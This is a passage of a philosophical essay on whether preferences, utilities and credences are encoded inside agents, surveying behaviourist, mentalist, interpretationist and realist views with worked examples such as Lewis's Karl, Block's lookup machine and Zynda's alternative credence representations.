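In her example, her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both drinks were available on both days. He knows that she prefers the taste of coffee, but that on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to keep her nerves down. If he models her choices in decision theory with "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea" as the outcomes, she seems to strictly prefer each drink to the other, which is inconsistent. He can't call her indifferent, because on each day she would have made the same choice even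 if her drink had been slightly harder to get.

The usual remedy is to describe the outcomes in more detail, for example "coffee on a morning with no meeting, with time to spare and enough left for the flatmate". If ten yes-or-no circumstances can affect her choice, there are 2,048 outcomes of this kind. Anyone who thinks the preferences in the model are mental causes must suppose that she has attitudes to these detailed outcomes and that those attitudes cause her choices.

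Thoma thinks this is often false. In her example, she is still tired on an ordinary morning and thinks only of some delicious coffee. She would have thought twice if there had been a meeting, so her choices are consistent, but she never forms a view about the complete outcome. She cites evidence that people who are asked about detailed options typically construct their preferences on the spot. Some psychological theories include an overall assessment of each option, but many do not. In decision field theory, for instance, people attend to one aspect of an option at a time and add up the evaluations until the total crosses a threshold, so they may choose before considering every aspect.

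Thoma drinks the coffee intentionally and for a reason, its taste, so a mentalist (someone who thinks preferences are states of mind) would be wrong to dismiss these cases as thoughtless behaviour that decision theory was never about. She can foresee that making coffee will delay her by five minutes, but she does not intend the delay. The choice can also be rational, since coffee may best serve her desires overall. Deliberating further would take time and might not help, as there is evidence that people often end up happier with choices they made without weighing up reasons. A decision theory that required attitudes to complete outcomes would exclude many sensible choices.

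Such attitudes would not explain much anyway. If a child swaps one picture card for another and says she did it "because I preferred it", we still don't know what she liked about the new card. It might have been prettier, or it might have completed a set.

Thoma argues that even if people weigh up the complete outcomes unconsciously, we gain nothing by supposing that this weighing produces an attitude which then causes the choice, when it could produce the choice directly. This is much like the difference between Averager, which calculates a value for each option, and Balance, which never does. An observer who sees only choices has no reason to assume the intermediate attitude. That is a good reason to leave it out of economic theory, but it doesn't show that people lack it.

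In another reply, Beck asks why a preference has to be a single attitude. It could be the whole mechanism that leads Thoma to choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings, including the parts that are inactive on a given morning. This seems to meet her objection. It also makes a preference a real inner cause without requiring the mechanism to take any particular form.

### Electrons and brains

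Dietrich and List are mentalists, and their main argument is that economists should treat unobservable things as other scientists do. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody sees directly, because their best theories require them and because electrons leave tracks in a cloud chamber. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived, which they can't observe either. Economic models contain preference relations and utility functions as well as choices. Dietrich and List therefore conclude that economists should provisionally accept that preferences are real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those models.

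They add that different explanations can fit the same choices. In an example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest who prefers larger apples takes the medium one when offered a large, a medium and a small apple, but takes the small one when the large one is gone. He may have complicated preferences about apples in particular situations, or he may be following a rule of politeness. We can't tell which from his choices so far, but we could ask him or see what he does in a new situation. It is hard to believe that there is no fact about which explanation is right just because one kind of evidence doesn't reveal it.

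Moscati objects that this approach makes whatever a theory mentions "real by fiat". The approach also assumes that the best theory of choice mentions preferences, but Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer developed theories in which people apply simple rules and have no need of preferences. The objection matters for Lookup because expected utility theory predicts its choices perfectly, although its table holds only comparisons. This success is some evidence that Lookup has something like preferences, but it would be a mistake to infer that Lookup stores a separate quantity for each drink.

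Dietrich and List think that a preference is defined, at least in part, by the role it plays in motivating action, and that many different physical states could play that role. They therefore reject the idea, which the comparison with electrons might suggest, that researchers should look for preferences in the brain. Suppose a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. We can say that it wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If it then smells food in the living room, we can easily predict where it will go. An explanation that traced every nerve signal would be unmanageable, and nobody would know how to adjust it for the new smell. Dietrich and List allow that evidence from neuroeconomics, the study of choice through brain activity, may help decide between rival theories, but they do not want it to replace explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. They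 think Gul and Pesendorfer made a reasonable case for a "brainless economics" but mistook it for a case for leaving out the mind as well.

Behaviourists and mentalists disagree about whether preferences are real but agree that economists can usually ignore how the brain holds them. Dietrich and List, who are mentalists, also accept that a theory may capture only the structure of a mental state, and that most economists think there is no fact about which of the many equivalent utility functions is right. Their mentalism is therefore compatible with many ways of encoding preferences.

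### Choices and beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows the agent's beliefs. Beck illustrates this with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. An economist who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict his later choices badly. Many combinations of belief and preference can produce the same choice, so Hausman concludes that a preference can't be identical to a choice. He takes preferences to be "total comparative evaluations", judgements that take account of everything the agent considers relevant. Thoma thinks people often lack such attitudes.

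Thoma concedes part of this in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). Economists must describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them, so Sam's choice should be described as a spoonful of avocado. She calls this a limited mentalism, because it brings in beliefs about the options but not motives. Her rule is to include a feature in the description whenever the agent would choose differently if he believed it was absent.

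Beck asks why these features matter and others don't. The obvious answer is that these are the ones the agent's preferences respond to. If so, Thoma has brought motives back under another name. That explanation is probably right, but an economist can apply the rule without it. She could tell Sam what is on the spoon and see whether he still eats it. Relying on Sam's belief about the spoon is still a significant concession for a view that began by excluding the mind, because the belief is a state of Sam, and he must hold it in some form.

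Games, like beliefs, are a difficulty for the behavioural view. Game theorists rely on players' preferences between outcomes that no player can choose alone, because the outcomes also depend on what the others do. Defenders can appeal to what the players would choose if they could, but *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

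### Beck's case against the revival

Beck's paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo* replies directly to Clarke, Vredenburgh and Thoma. His most interesting argument is about causation. On one popular account, X causes Y if Y would change under an intervention that changes X and affects other things only through X. Some philosophers have hoped that this account would let preferences be both choices and causes, since one choice could then cause another.

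Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea. By the Independence axiom, she should also choose a ticket that gives her coffee if a coin lands heads over one that gives her tea on heads, with nothing on tails in either case. To test whether the choice of drink causes the choice of ticket, we would have to change the first without changing whatever lies behind it, perhaps by steering her hand to the tea. We would expect her to take the coffee ticket anyway, because whatever made her want coffee is still there. We would have to change that underlying cause to change both choices.

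Averager behaves as Beck would predict. If someone jams its output so that it hands back the wrong drink, the numbers in its memory and its later choices stay the same. The argument shows that consistent choices have causes inside the agent. Few defenders of the behavioural view would deny this, and they can accept it without calling those causes "preferences".

Behaviourists could say instead that a preference links contexts to choices, so that a change of context causes a change of choice. Beck answers with an example from Francesco Guala. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and regrets that there will be no fair, whereas Vince hates Christmas fairs. A behaviourist can distinguish them by what each would do if the neighbours started to give. But Tony's regret is evidence of the difference before anyone gives, and Beck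 thinks this is hard to explain if preferences are only patterns of choice. This seems to be an advantage for the mentalist.

Beck also argues that a utility function carries information about the mechanism behind an agent's choices, because it excludes every mechanism that couldn't produce all of them. For instance, a function that always ranks coffee above tea excludes a mechanism that switches to tea before meetings. It is debatable how much this adds, because anyone who counts hypothetical choices as part of the pattern would also reject that function for such an agent. The information is also limited, since the utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 exclude an agent that always takes the nearest drink but not Averager, Lookup or Balance.

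### Describing choices and giving advice

The best reading of decision theory may depend on how it is used. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) concludes that treating credences and utilities as psychologically real is better for describing how people choose, but that we cannot do without the behavioural reading for saying how they ought to choose.

The behavioural view makes more sense given that the standard argument for maximising expected utility assumes the theorem's function is the agent's true utility function. On the behavioural view this assumption is trivially true, because there is no other utility function for the theorem's function to match. If utilities are psychological quantities, someone still has to show why a rational agent should average them by probability instead of, say, giving extra weight to the worst outcome.

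The behavioural reading may not give an agent enough advice. According to Buchak's (2009) review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Bermúdez argues that this reading tells an agent to make its preferences consistent but can't restrict what it chooses in a new situation. Even if Okasha is right, the advice concerns consistency, and Lookup is exactly as consistent as Averager, so an agent that followed the advice perfectly would have no reason to start storing utilities.

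### Indifference or denial

The arguments for the behavioural view support the conclusion that economists needn't care how agents encode their preferences, but not that there is nothing to encode. Gul and Pesendorfer's defence works because their models make no claims about what is inside people. If they claimed that people store no utilities, a discovery about brains could refute them. Averager also shows that the same claim can't be true of agents in general.

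If "preference" just means a pattern of choices, then a preference is trivially not inside the agent, much as a train's punctuality is not one of its parts. But something about the train, the track and the timetable makes the train punctual, and something makes the agent choose as it does. The question about encoding is about what causes the choices, and it remains even if "preference" is defined as the pattern they form.

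Thoma comes closest to a case for denying that preferences are stored, because she gives evidence that people often form no attitude to the detailed outcomes in a decision model. But this evidence comes from psychology, so someone who refused to consider what happens inside the agent could not use it. It is also compatible with a person storing a good deal. Thoma accepts that she prefers the taste of coffee and wants to be calm at meetings, and that these attitudes help cause her choices. They resemble the statements in a CP-net, and she could store a few of them explicitly without ever having ranked the 2,048 outcomes.

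## The interpretationist view: preferences are real but have no required format

Interpretationists agree with mentalists such as Dietrich and List that people really have preferences. But for interpretationists, someone prefers tea to coffee if the interpretation that makes best sense of her includes that preference. They don't think of the preference as a separate thing inside her that a scientist might one day find. Many different inner workings could support the same interpretation, so the preference needs no particular form of storage.

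### Lewis on interpreting Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and what every particle in his body does, but not yet knowing what he believes, wants or means. Lewis asked how the physical facts determine the rest. He used the imaginary case to make this question vivid, not to propose a practical method.

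The constraints on the interpreter come from common-sense platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to each other, to perception and to action. Lewis treated these platitudes as a theory, usually called folk psychology, and thought decision theory systematizes its core. Two of his six principles matter most here. The Rationalization Principle requires that the beliefs and desires we assign to Karl give him good reasons for his behaviour, so that what he does has the highest expected utility among his alternatives. The Principle of Charity requires us to assign him the attitudes he ought to have, while allowing for mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training. The other four mostly concern Karl's language.

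Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, defines each mental state by what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Since these causes and effects include other mental states, he defines all the states together. A state can count as a desire even if it fits the definition imperfectly. Philosophers call this approach functionalism, although Lewis wrote that he did not know whether he was a functionalist, because people disagreed about what the word meant. He also compared mental facts to a picture on a grid of a million light and dark dots. The picture really exists, but it is nothing more than the dots.

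Inner states still matter to Lewis, even though a causal role does not specify a format. The physical facts about Karl include the causal relations among his inner states, and whether one of those states is a desire depends on what it normally does in people like him. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, illustrates this with a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state generally does in 58Cs. A defective 58C in the same state still has that number in register 17, even though the state has the wrong effects in that machine.

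An interpretation can also assign a whole system of beliefs and desires to a person's total physical state, without matching each desire to a part of the brain. Balance's three wires together could likewise count as its whole set of preferences. Lewis preferred to identify particular attitudes with partial physical states, but he did not require those states to be sentences or numbers.

### Davidson on interpreting a speaker

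Donald Davidson's interpreter has to work out what someone's words mean, what she believes and what she wants. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he proposed to model this task on decision theory, using only evidence available to someone who does not understand the language. He could not use Ramsey's method of measuring beliefs, because it involves offering people gambles described in words that the interpreter would already have to understand.

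Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain his solution in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. The interpreter observes which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true, without knowing what either sentence means. From the pattern of these preferences, the interpreter identifies the expression that means "not both", which is enough to define "not", "and" and "or". For example, "not both *p* and *p*" means "not *p*". The interpreter can then use Jeffrey's theory to work out how probable the speaker thinks each sentence is, and so which sentences she holds true. Finally, the interpreter follows a principle of charity and assigns meanings that make as many of those sentences as possible true.

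Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are puzzled by how this procedure begins. If a speaker picks one sentence over another, how does the interpreter know whether she wants the chosen sentence to be true or only believes that it is?

### From behaviour to attitudes

Lewis and Davidson were both impressed by Bolker's theorem for Jeffrey's theory, because it seems to lead from behaviour to the mind. The argument goes like this:

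1. From a person's dispositions to behave, the interpreter works out her preferences.
2. If those preferences satisfy the Bolker–Jeffrey axioms, the interpreter uses the theorem to derive credences and utilities that represent them.
3. The interpreter concludes that the person has those credences and utilities, because having them consists in being representable in this way.

Only step 2 is mathematics. The premise in step 3 is a philosophical claim about what credences and utilities are, which Bolker's proof does not establish. Without it, as Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg have argued, the theorem shows only that we can represent someone as having certain attitudes. Interpretationists have a serious argument for the premise, but it depends on their claim that the platitudes of folk psychology define "belief" and "desire". If so, there is nothing more to having these attitudes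 than fitting the theory well enough.

Step 1 is also harder than it looks. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) asks us to imagine that Karl can do any of a hundred things. He does his favourite, so we learn nothing about how he ranks his 83rd choice against his 84th. The usual answer is to ask what he would do if those were his only two options. But to believe he had only two options, Karl would have to revise many of his other beliefs, and his choice might reflect the revised beliefs instead of his actual preferences. If his beliefs did not change, it would be hard to explain why he no longer did his favourite thing.

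Lewis relied instead on what Karl would do if his evidence had been different. Elliott argues that this does not reveal the whole ranking either. To compare Karl's 83rd and 84th choices, we would need him to have evidence equivalent to the proposition that he will do one or the other. Sensory evidence consists of sights, sounds and smells, and is never equivalent to such a proposition.

### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

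Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the existing representation theorems would not do what interpretationists need, even if the interpreter knew all of an agent's preferences. They say that each theorem leaves the interpretation underdetermined, does not apply to ordinary agents, or requires information that the interpreter cannot have.

Jeffrey's theory leaves the interpretation underdetermined. Suppose a canteen will serve tea, coffee or water today, and Karla has preferences about which it will be. Here are two interpretations of her, with desirabilities measured from a zero point at "something or other will happen":

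| The canteen serves | Interpretation A: probability | Interpretation A: desirability | Interpretation B: probability | Interpretation B: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.30 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Coffee | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Water | 0.30 | −1 | 0.15 | −2 |

B is A with each probability multiplied by 1 + ½*d*, where *d* is the desirability in A, and each desirability divided by the same amount. The new desirability, *d*/(1 + ½*d*), rises whenever *d* rises, so the order of preference stays the same. Combinations also keep their place in the order. "Tea or coffee" has a desirability of about 0.43 in A and 0.35 in B, which is between tea and coffee in both. Karla's preferences therefore fit both interpretations equally well, but she thinks coffee is more likely than tea in A and less likely than tea in B.

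Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's own example concerns whether Karla thinks a successful career together with snow in London is more likely than a successful career together with snow in Copenhagen. There is plausibly a fact about this, but her preferences do not determine it. In Davidson's version, the problem also affects meaning. If Karla's preferences fit probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two sentences, and also fit 0.4 and 0.6, the interpreter cannot tell which sentence she holds true, and the principle of charity supports different translations depending on which probabilities are used. Her preferences would determine which propositions she thinks more likely if her desires had no upper limit, so that for everything she considered there was something she would like more. But it is hard to see why having beliefs would require limitless desires.

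Savage's theorem delivers unique credences, but it does not apply to ordinary agents because it requires preferences about acts that produce the same outcome whatever happens. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed that two such acts are enough, which is a great improvement, but two are still too many. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, there must be an act with the same consequence whether that happens or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. She cannot perform such an act and would not believe that anyone could. If having beliefs required preferences about these acts, perhaps nobody would have any beliefs.

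Other theorems remove the ambiguity in Jeffrey's theory by adding information. Joyce adds facts about which propositions Karla thinks more likely, but the interpreter was supposed to discover these facts about her mind. Richard Bradley adds preferences about "if" sentences. Karla might rather learn that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine than learn that if there is beef there will be beer. The interpreter could offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but no ordinary choice would reveal which "if" sentence she would rather have true. Davidson's interpreter could show her the sentences, but could not yet know which word meant "if", because the method works only for words like "and" and "or". Savage's theory has a similar problem, because the theorist chooses how to divide the world into states and acts, and Karla may think of her options differently.

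### Replies to the trilemma

Interpretationists have a good reply to the charge that the theorems do not apply to ordinary people. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that the constraints must be weak enough for everyone with attitudes to satisfy them. But Lewis required only that people roughly conform to folk psychology, and Elliott adds that Lewis's mature theory describes how typical people work. Karl can therefore be irrational, just as a 58C can be defective. This reply works less well for Savage's impossible acts, since typical people are not even approximately disposed to choose them.

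To deal with underdetermination, an interpretationist can appeal to Charity. If Karla has watched the canteen serve coffee more often than tea, Interpretation A is more charitable because its probabilities are more reasonable given what she has seen. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter would first need to know how she understood this evidence and what she believed before. But Lewis could reply that the interpreter uses Charity to assign her reasonable starting beliefs, without having to discover them. It is hard to define "reasonable" precisely enough to leave only one interpretation, and according to Elliott, Lewis said little about this. Lewis ended his paper with the "credo" that if we ever found two perfect but conflicting interpretations, this would prove that we had not found all the constraints. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it would be foolhardy to hope for a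 suitable theorem, because a constraint strong enough to settle Karla's beliefs is likely to be too strong for ordinary agents to meet.

Another option is to accept that some questions about Karla's attitudes have no answer. W. V. Quine argued that no translation is uniquely correct (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*). Davidson thought this indeterminacy was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade. The choice of scale for a utility function is harmless in this way, but Interpretations A and B disagree about what Karla expects for lunch. If she would immediately answer "coffee", it is hard to accept that there is no fact about what she expects.

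The interpretationist can also use more facts about what happens inside the agent to choose between interpretations. Elliott gives an example with three possibilities that neither Karl's behaviour nor his evidence distinguishes. One interpretation assigns them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9. A rival assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. The weighted average is 7 on both, so both predict the same choices. But suppose that one part of Karl's physical state corresponds to his beliefs and another to his values. If these parts were recombined, the first set of probabilities with the rival's values would give an average of 6, while the rival's probabilities with the first set of values would give 4.5. These differences might show up in behaviour.

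Even this method cannot distinguish the first interpretation from one that reverses both lists, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 9, 6 and 3. The method also makes interpretation depend on how the agent works inside, since beliefs and values must have separate physical bases that could combine in new ways. But it does not require the agent to store a number for each possibility.

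### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. To take the intentional stance towards a chess program, we assume that it wants to win, work out what it should believe about the board, and expect a sensible move. Dennett estimates that this usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves, but that is enough to be useful.

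Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that beliefs and desires can be real in the way patterns are, rather than mere conveniences for whoever makes the predictions. He prints frames, each made of 900 black and white dots that show five black bars with some random noise. Any frame can be described by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If there is not too much noise, it is shorter to specify the bars and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

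By this standard, Lookup's utilities are real. Each entry in its table needs at most two bits, so all 13,263,825 entries take about 26.5 million bits. A theorist can replace the table with the numbers 1, 0.6 and 0 and the expected utility rule. The pattern exists even though no entry in the table gives the utility of coffee.

Dennett calls his position mild realism. Fodor's realism is stronger. According to Stich's *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, Fodor holds that the inner states that cause behaviour divide up in roughly the same way as our talk of beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks this is very implausible. At the other extreme, Richard Rorty thinks the pattern we describe with such talk exists only in the observer's view, and Paul Churchland denies that there are beliefs at all. Dennett locates the pattern in behaviour, while Fodor looks for it in the brain, so Dennett has no reason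 to expect a distinct inner state for each preference.

### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine to test whether behaving intelligently is enough to be intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could discuss whether tea is better than coffee as sensibly as a person. Block thought it obvious that the machine had no intelligence of its own, and concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

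Block's point is about what having a mind consists in, and his machine can be a counterexample to a definition even if nobody could build it. With only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, the table would need 10³⁰ entries for the tenth turn alone. Anything we actually meet that converses this well must therefore work in some other way, so we can safely use its behaviour as evidence of a mind.

An interpretationist who cares only about behaviour could insist that the machine has beliefs and preferences, however strange this seems. The machine's replies would contain patterns in Dennett's sense. One could also say that the conversation expresses the attitudes of the programmers, who had to judge which replies were sensible. This explanation would not apply if the table had come about by chance.

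Lewis has a better answer, because his physical facts include the causal relations among inner states. If someone tells Karl that the canteen has run out of tea, he acquires a belief that can combine with his desires to affect where he walks, what he orders and what he tells a friend. Block's machine stores the replies it would give after the same news in separate entries. No common state produces them, so an engineer who changed one entry would change only one reply. Lewis can therefore deny that the machine believes the tea has run out, even though it would always say so.

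The same reasoning counts against attributing a utility for coffee to Lookup, but not to Balance, whose coffee wire affects every choice involving coffee. Folk psychology is probably too vague to settle how far an agent's choices must share a cause for the agent to have a preference. But if Lewis is right about Block's machine, encoding matters to some extent even for interpretationists. They can allow any format that lets the same attitude affect many different choices, which excludes some giant tables but does not require explicit storage.

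### Is it too easy to have preferences?

Another objection is that interpretation is too easy. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues against Lewis that, on one reading, any behaviour would confirm the principles of Charity and Rationalization. The principles would then let us describe Karl without helping us understand him.

In 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah gave a general construction that shows how easy it can be to attribute a utility function to an agent. The agent in the money pump ends up with the water it started with and less money. If the outcomes are complete histories instead of drinks, we can assign a utility of 1 to its exact sequence of trades and 0 to every other history. The agent then gets the highest possible utility by making the trades that lose it money.

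The construction also works when the agent reacts to events it cannot predict. A policy is a rule that gives an action for everything the agent might have observed and done so far. For any policy π that does not choose at random, define the utility of a history *h* as

*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one π gives at that point, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π has an expected utility of 1, whatever the probabilities of the events around it. An agent that departs from π with probability *q* has an expected utility of 1 − *q*. So π maximises expected utility. We can even say that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected *U*, and these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

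This does not contradict the theorem, which puts no limit on what can count as an outcome. The axioms rule out a cycle among tea, coffee and water only if the agent cares about drinks and nothing else. If outcomes are whole histories, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour. It also doesn't show how the agent's preferences are stored, because we wrote *U* by copying the policy and would have written the same function for any mechanism that followed that policy.

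Interpretationists can answer that not every available interpretation is good. Lewis could appeal to Charity, because a desire for one exact sequence of trades, for no further reason, is not a desire anyone ought to have. Dennett could point out that *U* compresses nothing, since writing it down requires first writing down the whole policy. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that Dennett counts an object as an intentional system only if assuming that it is rational helps us make useful predictions about it, and we can't predict anything with *U* until we already know what the agent will do.

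Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, under which a system really has a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation from the physical system. Lookup would presumably pass, because a short program can search its table for the tie that puts coffee at 0.6. A program that found elaborate preferences in a rock would have to contain most of them itself. These replies make the objection that preferences are too easy to attribute much less serious, but they rely on a standard of simplicity or reasonableness that is not among the axioms.

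### A formal version of the intentional stance

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, formalise this idea mathematically. They start with a system that, at each step, receives an input and produces an output, possibly at random. A theorist knows the system's policy, meaning the probability of each output after any sequence of inputs and outputs. The theorist imagines an environment that takes the system's outputs, returns inputs to it, and has a hidden signal for success. If no other policy would have a higher probability of at least one success in that environment, the theorist may treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted to succeed. The imagined environment, which they call a "teleo-environment", therefore combines a belief with a goal, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

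They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, although it may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible whatever the system does, every policy is equally good. A system is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it never acts at random. The proof that every deterministic system qualifies resembles Shah's construction, because it uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour permanently destroys its chance of success. So we can't identify agents just by checking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some goal.

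The framework also covers how attributed beliefs change. In one of its examples, an agent's first move has a 90% chance of success, but the agent gets no sign of whether it succeeded. Action A would bring a second success if the first move succeeded, but only action B would succeed if the first move failed. Since one success is enough, the agent should choose B. A theorist can interpret the agent as certain that its first move failed, or as 90% confident that it succeeded but with nothing to gain from a second success. These interpretations attribute very different beliefs but predict the same behaviour.

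Updating of the first kind, in which the agent always assumes that it has not yet succeeded, is always permissible for agents without cognitive limits but can fail for agents with limited memory. Suppose a driver must take the second exit from a motorway but cannot remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses the exit. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. McGregor and colleagues show that no attributed state that updates in this way fits the best policy for a version of this problem.

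McGregor and colleagues compare their results with the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker. Those theorems start from preferences, whereas this framework starts from behaviour, because we can infer a preference from a choice only if we already know the agent's beliefs. Starting from behaviour makes the representations much less unique. The classic representations of a given preference relation differ only by fairly simple transformations, but the teleo-environments that fit a single policy can be of entirely different kinds. The framework cannot yet rank them, so it does not capture Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others.

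It also leaves out the form in which an agent holds a belief. Someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without ever having formed the belief that the number of biscuits squared is 49, although both beliefs describe the same situation. McGregor and colleagues suggest that form matters for explaining delays and errors. An agent that stores "seven" would probably take longer to give the square than one that stores "49", and would sometimes get the multiplication wrong.

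## The realist view: utilities and credences as inner quantities

Realists about utilities and credences hold that the strengths of an agent's beliefs and desires exist apart from its preferences and help to cause them. When someone takes an umbrella, for example, her preference for taking it seems to result from how confident she is that it will rain and how much she dislikes getting wet. Constructivists hold that preferences come first and that a probability function is only a way of describing a pattern in them.

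### The case for inner quantities

The main argument for realism is that it explains why an agent's choices fit together. Suppose an agent has ranked thousands of bets on the weather, and every ranking fits a single credence in rain and a single utility for each prize. We would expect this if the same credence and utilities helped to produce all the rankings, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if each ranking had a separate cause.

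Averager and Balance are coherent for this kind of reason. Lookup is coherent only because whoever filled in its table made the entries agree, perhaps by using utilities. So the argument makes it likely that coherent choices have a common source, but that source could be outside the agent.

Credences also seem to explain things other than choices. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that people hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. They would have to think harder if the options were Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being an alien. The size of the gap between the two credences helps to explain the extra thought, and a ranking alone does not include the size of the gap.

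Beliefs also interact with emotions. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. A constructivist could account for this behaviour by assigning them a very low utility for touching cockroaches. But if we put every fear, habit and impulse into the utility function, it no longer describes what people want in the ordinary sense.

### One bet, six sets of numbers

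The realist's main difficulty is that very different credences can produce the same preferences. Let an agent's probability for rain be 0.3, and offer it a choice between a sure 2 and a bet worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. These amounts are utilities. The expected utilities are

bet: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

sure 2: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 2,

so the agent prefers the bet.

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that the same preferences also fit credences that break the laws of probability, as long as we change the rule for combining them with utilities. He replaced each probability *p* with 9*p* + 1. The agent's credence is now 3.7 in rain, 7.3 in dry weather and 10 in a certainty. These credences don't add up, since 3.7 and 7.3 make 11. The usual rule therefore gives the sure 2 a value of 22 if we consider rain and dry weather separately,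 but 20 if we treat them as one event. Zynda's adjusted rule avoids this by subtracting the utility once for each event:

bet: (3.7 × 10 − 10) + (7.3 × 0 − 0) = 27

sure 2: (3.7 × 2 − 2) + (7.3 × 2 − 2) = 18.

Both results are nine times the expected utility, because (9*p* + 1)*u* − *u* = 9*pu*. The same is true of every other option, so the two descriptions agree about all the agent's preferences.

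We can even describe the agent as thinking that rain is more likely than not. Let its probability for rain be 0.6, and let the utility of a prize depend on the weather. Such utilities are called state-dependent. Each prize is worth 0.3/0.6, or half, of its original utility in rain, and 0.7/0.4, or 1.75 times its original utility, in dry weather. Then

bet: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3

sure 2: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.

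State-dependent utilities are realistic. Ten pounds may be worth less on a wet day to someone who wants to spend it at an outdoor market. Savage's theorem assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. If an agent's actual credence in rain were 0.6 and it valued prizes in this state-dependent way, the theorem would assign the agent a credence of 0.3 in rain.

Edward Elliott adds further versions in a recent draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. The simplest multiplies every probability by 10. A multiplicative version replaces each probability *p* with a credence of 10 to the power *p*. An option's value is then the product of the credences, each raised to the power of the relevant utility, which is 10³ for the bet and 10² for the sure 2.

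A rank-dependent version adds a risk function, which changes how much weight the agent gives to its chance of doing better. For example, we could square the probabilities, so that the credence in rain is 0.09, and use a risk function that takes the square root. The chance of winning the bet then has its old weight of 0.3. This agent seems to consider rain very unlikely and to be strongly attracted to long shots.

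| Version | Credence in rain | Credence in dry weather | Value of the bet | Value of the sure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 3 | 7 | 30 | 20 |
| Zynda's 9*p* + 1 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 27 | 18 |
| Multiplicative | 2.00 | 5.01 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Rank-dependent | 0.09 | 0.49 | 3 | 2 |
| State-dependent | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 |

Offering the agent more bets would not help us choose between these versions, because they agree about every bet.

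### Zynda's weak realism

Zynda concluded that preferences alone can't show that an agent's credences obey the laws of probability, unless we assume that the agent maximises expected utility. He then considered weak realism, on which different descriptions of the same preferences describe the same beliefs, and only the properties that all the descriptions share are real. On this view, adding up is not a real property of the agent's beliefs, because the ordinary credences add up but those in the 9*p* + 1 version do not. Zynda thought that the order of the credences would still be real, so the agent would really find dry weather more likely than rain, but there would be no fact about how much more likely.

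Even the order of the credences may not remain. Zynda's principle covers any credences that can combine in some way with some representation of value to produce the same preferences. Taken literally, this includes the state-dependent version, in which rain is more likely than dry weather. If only shared properties are real, the agent has no opinion about which is more likely. A weak realist needs a reason to exclude that version and cannot get one from the agent's preferences.

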